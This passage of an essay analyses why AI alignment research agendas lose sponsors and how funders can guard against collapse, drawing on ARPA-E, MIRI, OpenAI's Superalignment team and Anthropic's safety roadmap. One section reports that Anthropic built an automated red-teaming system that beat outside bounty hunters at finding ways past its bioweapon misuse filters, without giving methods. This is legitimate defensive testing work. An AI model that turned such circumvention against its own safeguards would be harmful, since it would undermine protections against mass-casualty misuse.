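All five programmes were big, tied to buildings or machines, and funded mainly by governments. Alignment agendas usually have much smaller teams. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people left when the company dissolved it, and Resolution's new agent foundations team announced five members. If each of those five has an 80 per cent chance of staying another year, the chance that they all stay is only about 33 per cent. A large laboratory replaces people all the time, but a small theory group may lose half its knowledge of a problem when one person resigns. Departures also tend to cluster, because people who trust a leader often leave with them. The genome project continued after Watson resigned, but OpenAI dissolved Superalignment the same week its two leaders left.

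Small size therefore makes collapse more likely, but it also usually makes collapse less damaging, because the researchers can take their ideas elsewhere. Jan Leike was working on much the same problems at Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. But that works only if another employer wants the same work. MIRI's theorists could move just as easily, yet several of them spent two years without a common institution.

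Alignment agendas also have little physical infrastructure. Closing the Super Collider cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Clinch River's supporters could point to jobs across the country. A company can close an alignment team at little cost and without opposition from Congress. This makes a good agenda easier to end, but it also protects the field from continuing projects long after the case for them has failed. Clinch River lasted eight years after its economic case had failed, whereas Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after about a year of disappointing results.

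Computing power is the one expensive thing that many alignment agendas need, but it doesn't protect them as a tunnel protects a physics project. The half-dug tunnel for the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas was of little use to anyone else. The chips that run alignment experiments can also train commercial products, so the sponsor always has a reason to take them back. Outsiders may not notice when this happens, because the team keeps its name and staff while its experiments get smaller.

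### Sponsors who build the systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for alignment research on systems they sell, so the results may increase their sales or prevent a launch. The Energy Department wanted the Super Collider to succeed, but it had no product that an unwelcome discovery about the Higgs boson could delay.

Companies' commercial interest in alignment probably makes a complete withdrawal less likely. A company whose AI agents break into other people's computers needs someone who can find out why, and customers don't want a model that lies to them. But the same interest makes research more likely to drift towards problems that hurt the current product and away from those that will matter only in much more capable systems. Superalignment, the programme that ended, was working on future systems.

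It also makes any loss of support harder to notice. GAO could examine the accounts of Clinch River and the Super Collider and publish what was missing. No outside auditor has comparable access to how a company allocates computing power, and the people who know most about it are employees who risk their jobs by talking. Agendas funded by grants from charities or governments avoid much of this problem, though they have fewer potential sponsors and often still need the companies' models.

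### No agreed finish and somebody else's deadline

Nobody has agreed on what would count as solving alignment, whereas the genome project and the LHC had measurable targets. The genome project's sponsors could count the DNA letters sequenced. The LHC had a planned energy, and physicists found the Higgs boson even at about half of it.

Without a defined end point, an alignment agenda is somewhat more likely to collapse, because supporters can never tell a doubtful sponsor that the work is four-fifths done. But the main effect is to make collapse harder to notice. A company that moves its researchers from systems that don't exist yet to the flaws of this year's chatbot can truthfully say that it still funds alignment. An agenda can also keep producing papers after its main idea has failed, as long as somebody finds them interesting. Alignment teams have no subcontractors to keep them going,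 but researchers' careers and reputations, along with friendly donors, can have the same effect.

Alignment researchers also don't control their deadline. When the LHC ran out of money, CERN spread the payments over more years, and finding the Higgs boson in 2012 was almost as useful to physicists as finding it in 2008 would have been. An agenda that has to be ready before much more capable AI arrives may not have extra years. That deadline makes it more likely to lose support, and was part of the reason MIRI gave for letting its theorists go.

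The deadline also makes a collapse more damaging, which partly cancels the advantage of small, mobile teams. Suppose a team needs two years to find a new sponsor and gather its people again. That delay is a minor problem for a collider with a useful life of thirty years, but it uses up 40 per cent of the remaining time for an alignment agenda with five years left. If the agenda still needed four years of work when its sponsor left, the new sponsor would be funding work that the team could no longer finish before the deadline.

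## How funders and researchers guard against collapse

Funders and researchers have tried several ways to stop a programme from losing its support, or to limit the damage when it does. Most of these are old and popular, but there is little evidence about how well they work.

### Planned stopping

A sponsor who cannot stop a failing project early will probably stop it late, after it has cost more and embarrassed more people. Planning when to stop a project is a remedy for vague milestones, and it can also help when outside progress overtakes the project's plan.

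The simplest form is a list of questions to answer before the work starts. DARPA still uses the ones that George Heilmeier introduced when he ran the agency in the 1970s. In the current version, DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, researchers have to explain:

- what they want to do, in plain language;
- how people do it now, and where that falls short;
- what is new about their approach, and why it should work;
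- who would care if it did;
- what the risks are;
- what it will cost;
- how long it will take;
- which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it has succeeded.

These questions would have exposed some of the problems that ended earlier programmes. If somebody had asked the Fifth Generation's engineers every year how people were currently running logic programs, they would have had to compare their special machines with ordinary workstations. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a final exam of sorts, to convince other researchers by 2027, but no mid-term exam. ARPA-H (2024), the American agency for high-risk health research, has added questions about patients' access to the results and how people might misperceive a programme.

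None of DARPA's eight questions is about the sponsor, though. The ministry that paid for the winter battery could have answered them all well without knowing what it would do if gas became cheap. A useful addition would be, "What result, or what change outside the programme, would make us stop?" Nobody seems to have tested whether asking such questions improves research, and a sponsor can still withdraw after getting good answers. DARPA cut its speech research even though Harpy had passed its final test.

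A stage gate does more, because the sponsor decides in advance when it will continue, change or stop a programme. Suppose the ministry funds ten battery designs for three years at €1 million a year each, and two of them would eventually work. Funding all ten to the end costs €30 million, while stopping five after the first year reduces the total to €20 million. The ministry still gets as many successes per euro if two-thirds of the good designs survive the gate. Choosing at random would keep half of them on average, so the ministry's judgement needs to be only a little better than chance.

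### What ARPA-E did with its power to stop

The best data come from ARPA-E, a US Energy Department agency that has funded high-risk energy research since 2009. The Department of Energy (2025) says strict milestones let the agency move money quickly to the most promising technologies. The records suggest it used this power quite gently.

ARPA-E's researchers agree on milestones with a programme director before they start, then report to the director every quarter. The director rates each project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major one and may not recover. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analysed these ratings for the National Academies' 2017 review, *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, and found that about 55 per cent were green, 38 per cent yellow and 7 per cent red.

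A red rating was serious but often temporary. Of the projects rated red in one quarter, 66 per cent were still red in the next, 29 per cent had moved to yellow and 5 per cent to green. If ARPA-E had ended every project after two consecutive red quarters, it would have ended about two-thirds of those that turned red, including some that later recovered.

ARPA-E ended only 25 projects early. The review puts the number of completed projects at 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the share ended early was between 6 and 11 per cent. The average project got an extra $0.2 million and half a year. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) also reports that ARPA-E expanded budgets and timelines more often than it cut them.

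Directors also changed milestones. At least 45 per cent of projects had one added or deleted, and the share with any change is probably higher, because the database did not reliably record changes within a milestone. When a team missed a target, the director tried to find out whether the research had gone badly or the target had been too ambitious. That is sensible management, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a milestone was corrected or merely lowered, especially as ARPA-E did not systematically record the reasons for changes.

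*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E staff responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. It also found that projects ARPA-E had shortened or cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size. The reduced projects may have been worse, or some may have been stopped too early. A team with a three-year plan may have been saving its main experiment for the third year, in which case stopping it after two wasted some good work.

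All this is one body of evidence, because Goldstein and Kearney supplied the data for the National Academies' review and the four people who wrote the 2018 paper had all taken part in that review. It also lacks a comparison group of similar projects that nobody was allowed to stop. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive if the agency also takes large risks at the start. The data are consistent with this but do not prove it.

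About 70 per cent of ARPA-E's projects changed programme director at least once, and the National Academies found no sign that this harmed them, probably because the money and milestones were already set out in writing, so a project didn't depend on one person's enthusiasm. This finding is directly relevant to OpenAI, where the Superalignment team lost its most powerful advocate.

In alignment, the best example of a funder stopping work quickly is ARIA's cancellation of an £18 million phase of Safeguarded AI. It went well partly because the programme kept the money, so its director lost no funding by admitting that the plan was out of date. However, ARIA had not planned a go/no-go review at that point, and one a few months earlier would have spared the applicants a lot of work.

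The power to stop projects also passes to the next sponsor, who may have different priorities. In 2017 and 2018 the Energy Department reviewed its grants against a new administration's priorities, and GAO found that this had delayed ARPA-E projects and made it hard for teams to keep or hire staff. In October 2025 the department ended 321 awards worth about $7.5 billion, including some of ARPA-E's. In *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion*, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the previous administration had rushed many awards through with inadequate paperwork, but only 26 per cent of the cancelled awards dated from its last weeks. The cuts fell largely on states and districts that Democrats represented, according to *The High Cost of Retreat* by the Clean Air Task Force, which campaigns for clean energy and so isn't neutral. Even so, missed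 milestones do not seem to have been the main reason for the cuts.

Planned stopping also works badly if nobody can measure progress. Azoulay and colleagues describe an ARPA-E programme on electricity storage that required a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, a figure the industry later adopted as its own benchmark. They doubt that ARPA-style management would suit the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to transform understanding of the human brain, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. Progress towards a complete account of a neural network is also hard to measure, whereas finding 80 of 100 problems planted in a model is a measurable target, like the storage cost.

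### Published goals with dates

Planned stopping is mostly an arrangement between a funder and a team. If the funder is also the company doing the work, outsiders may never learn that a goal has changed. Publishing dated goals makes such changes easier to see.

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in making its safety goals public. Its February 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) hopes that public deadlines will act as a "forcing function" on departments that have to work together. It logs every change and keeps the old wording of goals it has completed, changed or dropped in *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026). The public roadmap omits some details, but all full-time employees can read the complete version.

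The table shows three of the goals.

| Goal | Measure | Threshold | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find ways round safeguards (completed) | Findings compared with those of outside bounty hunters | At least as substantial overall | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic |
| Plan for extreme security (revised) | An inventory of components, with estimates of cost and time | A finished analysis | 15 May 2026, then 30 September | Anthropic |
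| Uphold Claude's constitution (retired) | Several checks on training data and behaviour | None for most of them | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic |

The completed goal concerned the filters that stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past these filters, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together. Anthropic built an automated system and tested it on eight questions against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

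The goal is close to a falsifiable milestone, and Anthropic reached it almost three months early. However, the published comparison covers only biological weapons, although the goal also included chemical ones. Anthropic also judged for itself that its findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and by early December it had not published the detailed account it had promised.

The revised goal was a small project to find out how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. Ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months because it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. The delay was reasonable, and announcing it before the deadline was candid. In October Anthropic said that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, although it had not focused on the physical controls. It also renamed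 a companion project on "provable inference", a way to prove which model produced an output, because the old name suggested too narrow an approach. A sceptic could say that Anthropic made its goals easier to meet.

The most important change for alignment came on the same day, when Anthropic retired the goal of upholding Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic had kept the document up to date and reported alignment tests for its models. But it had challenged its own safety arguments less extensively than planned, and it had stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic said it needed time to reflect on which goals would help alignment most. The only dated alignment goal left in the roadmap was a promise to publish changes to the constitution within 90 days.

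The archive worked well here, since anyone can compare what Anthropic promised in February with what it reported in October. But it can't show whether the company dropped the goal because it had learned something or because the work was difficult. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't carry them out, and only Anthropic can judge whether it has kept to that.

Anthropic released the roadmap with a new version of its main safety policy, which dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if the company could not make its models safe enough. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They came to see the roadmap as a valuable addition, but would have liked Anthropic to promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for each goal. Zvi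 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher and called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic could change it at any time. In October, Dario Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

The suggestion about minimum resources is probably the most useful of these, because a date for outside review doesn't give a research team any computing power. But the team also needs outsiders to be able to check that it receives the resources. OpenAI's pledge to Superalignment specified an amount but included no way to check it.

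### Outside review

Outside reviewers can provide the independent review that Anthropic's roadmap lacks. They help guard against vague milestones and can also warn a sponsor that experts in the field are losing faith, as the mediators did at the Human Brain Project.

The best-known review of an alignment agenda took place in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked its technical advisers and a group of academics to read MIRI's recent papers on agent foundations, and it published anonymised reviews of three of the papers. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively little progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other work that Open Philanthropy might fund. It held the second view only tentatively, because some advisers thought that versions of the research could be valuable. MIRI strongly disagreed with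 the assessment, which also compared the papers to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. It thought MIRI had done good in ways the papers did not show, partly by drawing attention to the problem early. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. One reason was that a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's paper on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2020 it announced a two-year grant of about $7.7 million, partly with another donor's money.

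Reviewers criticised MIRI's programme, but its funding from Open Philanthropy grew. The increase can be defended, because logical induction was a real result and a second review is useful only if the funder is willing to change its mind. Still, one reader's enthusiasm is weak evidence for such a large increase. MIRI's later secrecy was a bigger problem, because it left outside reviewers with much less to read. In the same year that it received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, MIRI announced that its secret project had failed.

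Reviewers can also be too friendly or too hostile, because in a small field almost everyone who can follow the work has a stake in it. Specialists in logic programming praised the Fifth Generation, whereas some of Open Philanthropy's advisers worked on machine-learning approaches to safety that competed with MIRI's. Average scores also hide disagreement among reviewers. When two proposals had the same average, ARPA-E, unusually, was more likely to fund the one whose scores were further apart. A project that some experts love and others dismiss may be worth a small grant, particularly if the funder can stop it later.

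Anthropic has moved a little towards outside judges. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). This partly answers Williams and Freund, who complained in March that such reviews would happen only in narrow circumstances. But the new power does not cover the roadmap's goals.

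### Steadier money

Good reviews don't help much if the sponsor runs out of money or patience first. Longer grants help when decisions such as yearly votes and quarterly compute budgets come round too often.

A ten-year programme funded yearly needs nine renewals after the first approval, while one funded by three-year grants needs three. If the chance of renewal is 90 per cent each time, the first programme has a 39 per cent chance of lasting ten years and the second has a 73 per cent chance. But more can change in three years than in one. If a sponsor's interest fades steadily, the chance of each three-year renewal may be only 73 per cent (0.9<sup>3</sup>), and the chance of lasting ten years is 39 per cent again. Longer grants therefore protect a programme from temporary losses of support, but only delay its end if the sponsor has permanently lost interest. The space station, for example,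 survived by one vote in 1993 and had a majority of 123 a year later, so a longer grant would have been useful to it in 1993.

ARPA-E protects new projects by setting aside their full cost at the start, often for three years, in case Congress cuts its next budget to zero. This makes it hard to plan for longer, whereas DARPA, with about ten times the money and a safer budget, can pursue a goal for decades. The terminations of 2025 also showed that a government can still withdraw money it has set aside.

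A wind-down grant pays for the last months of a programme after the funder has decided to leave. When Open Philanthropy stopped running its own criminal-justice reform programme in 2021, it gave $50 million to Just Impact, a new organisation led by the programme's former staff. For a small alignment team that spends $1.5 million a year, six months of funding would cost $750,000. The researchers could finish their experiments and look for other sponsors while they still had salaries. The FTX Future Fund's grantees got no such grant, and a promise of one would have been worthless once FTX went bankrupt. Wind-down money is safe from a funder's bankruptcy only if somebody else already holds it.

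An endowment is the strongest protection. The team, or a charity behind it, invests a large sum and spends only part of it each year. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute uses its endowment to support biologists for years and lets them change direction. Azoulay and colleagues cite an earlier study in which these scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified ones with ordinary government grants for fixed projects. Some of the difference may come from the institute's selection of promising scientists, although the study tried to allow for that.

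But endowments are expensive. A team that spends $1.5 million a year needs an endowment of $37.5 million if it draws 4 per cent annually, and that sum would pay for five such teams for five years. A sponsor who expects AGI within five years will prefer to fund the five teams, while one who thinks it may be thirty years away has more reason to choose the endowment. An endowed team can also carry on long after its idea has failed, because nobody has the power to stop it.

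### Several funders

A programme can also spread the risk across several funders. A funder with a 90 per cent chance of staying each year has about a 35 per cent chance of staying for ten years. If a programme has three such funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one stays for all ten years is about 72 per cent (1 − 0.651<sup>3</sup>).

Having three funders instead of one makes it much more likely that at least one stays, but that one may be paying only a third of the budget. There is a 28 per cent chance that at least two stay and a 4 per cent chance that all three do. A theory group that can shrink from six people to two gets most of the benefit of having three funders. A programme that needs its whole budget to run one big experiment is worse off with three funders than with one, unless those who stay are willing to pay more.

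Funders also tend to leave for the same reasons. Suppose that in any year a shock could drive all three away, such as a crash in technology shares or a scandal in the field. In the table below, each funder still has a 90 per cent chance of staying each year, and only the cause of the departures changes.

| Yearly chance of a shock that drives everyone away | Chance that at least one of three funders stays ten years |
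|---|---|
| 0% | 72% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 8% | 43% |
| 10% | 35% |

In the last row, three funders are no better than one. In the middle row, even a hundred funders would give only a 60 per cent chance, because that is the chance that ten years pass without a shock. Adding a different kind of funder therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind.

This matters in alignment because so much of the funding comes from the technology industry. Two of the field's main sponsors faltered together in 2022, and newer sources may have the same weakness. Amodei has pointed to a 5 per cent stock contribution that Anthropic made to a public benefit fund. If such a fund supported alignment research and kept its shares, a crash that made AI companies cut their safety budgets would also reduce the fund's value. A government's budget is less exposed to share prices, though elections can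 change it.

Having several funders also creates the problems of a coalition. Each may want different results, and a team of five with three funders can spend a lot of time writing separate reports. The funders can help by agreeing on one set of milestones and one review.

### Preserving the work

Some programmes will end whatever anyone does, but researchers can still make sure that others can use what they learned. This reduces the damage from a collapse and is especially valuable when the next team has little time.

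Open tools are the easiest part of a programme to save. ARIA intends to release Safeguarded AI's software openly, and David Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use it to train models that write proofs. If they do, the tools could outlive the programme. But outsiders must also be able to run the software, and few could run the Fifth Generation's. A good test is whether a stranger can install the software and repeat a result without the original team's help.

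Negative results are harder to preserve, because a researcher who has just lost a job has little reason to write up a failure. But a report can save much more work than it takes to write. Suppose it takes one researcher a month, and without it, each of three later teams has a one in five chance of wasting a researcher's year on the same idea. The report saves about seven months of work on average. Google DeepMind published disappointing results from its tests of sparse autoencoders, so other groups could decide for themselves whether to keep working on them. MIRI gave few details of its failed secret project, so outsiders still can't tell which ideas to avoid. A funder could hold back the last part of a grant until the team delivers a report, or pay for an extra month to write it.

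When researchers leave a programme, they take with them any knowledge that was never written down. Independent organisations can hire some of them. METR, for example, recruited Joe Benton from Anthropic's safety team in 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. He left by choice, so this isn't a case of an organisation rescuing a displaced researcher, but it shows that researchers inside the companies can find work elsewhere. That option may also give those who stay more freedom to object.

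Organisations that take in displaced researchers are selective. METR, for example, needs people who can test models, so it would have had less use for MIRI's displaced theorists. A fund that paid displaced researchers for six months, whatever their speciality, would be cheap compared with training new ones. It would have to make decisions quickly. It would also have to be financially independent of the field's main sponsors, or it might run out of money just when researchers needed it.

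### Patience and accountability

Any safeguard that protects a good programme from an impatient sponsor also protects a bad one. If Congress had been unable to cancel projects, physicists would probably have finished the Super Collider, but taxpayers would also have had to pay to finish the Clinch River reactor after its purpose had disappeared.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives scientists years of freedom, while ARPA-E asks them for results every quarter. Azoulay and colleagues argue that ARPA-E also leaves room for exploration, but gives most of that freedom to the programme directors, who choose the goals and can tolerate failures across many projects. This works if the directors are good and the goal is measurable. For research that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as agent foundations, quarterly ratings would mostly reward researchers for whatever is easy to report.

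A reasonable compromise is to guarantee funding for a fixed period and make any further grant depend on a review. Suppose a funder gives a small theory team $1.5 million a year for three years, with no yearly renewal. Before the work starts, the funder and the team agree on a few open problems and name outside reviewers, who report after two years. If the report is good, the funder prepares a new grant; otherwise, the team uses the third year to wind down, which costs the funder at most $1.5 million more than stopping at once. If the team instead had a 90 per cent chance of renewal each year, one such team in ten would lose its money after the first year, before the reviewers had looked at its work.

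This is harder to arrange inside an AI company, because the executives who set the goals also control the computing power and judge the results. They can lose patience with a project and answer to no one for how they judge it. Anthropic has said it will publish more about its thinking on alignment goals. If it sets a new goal, it could promise the researchers a minimum amount of computing power until the deadline and name an outsider to judge the result. The researchers could then finish the work even if the company's priorities changed, and the company could not declare the project a success on its own.
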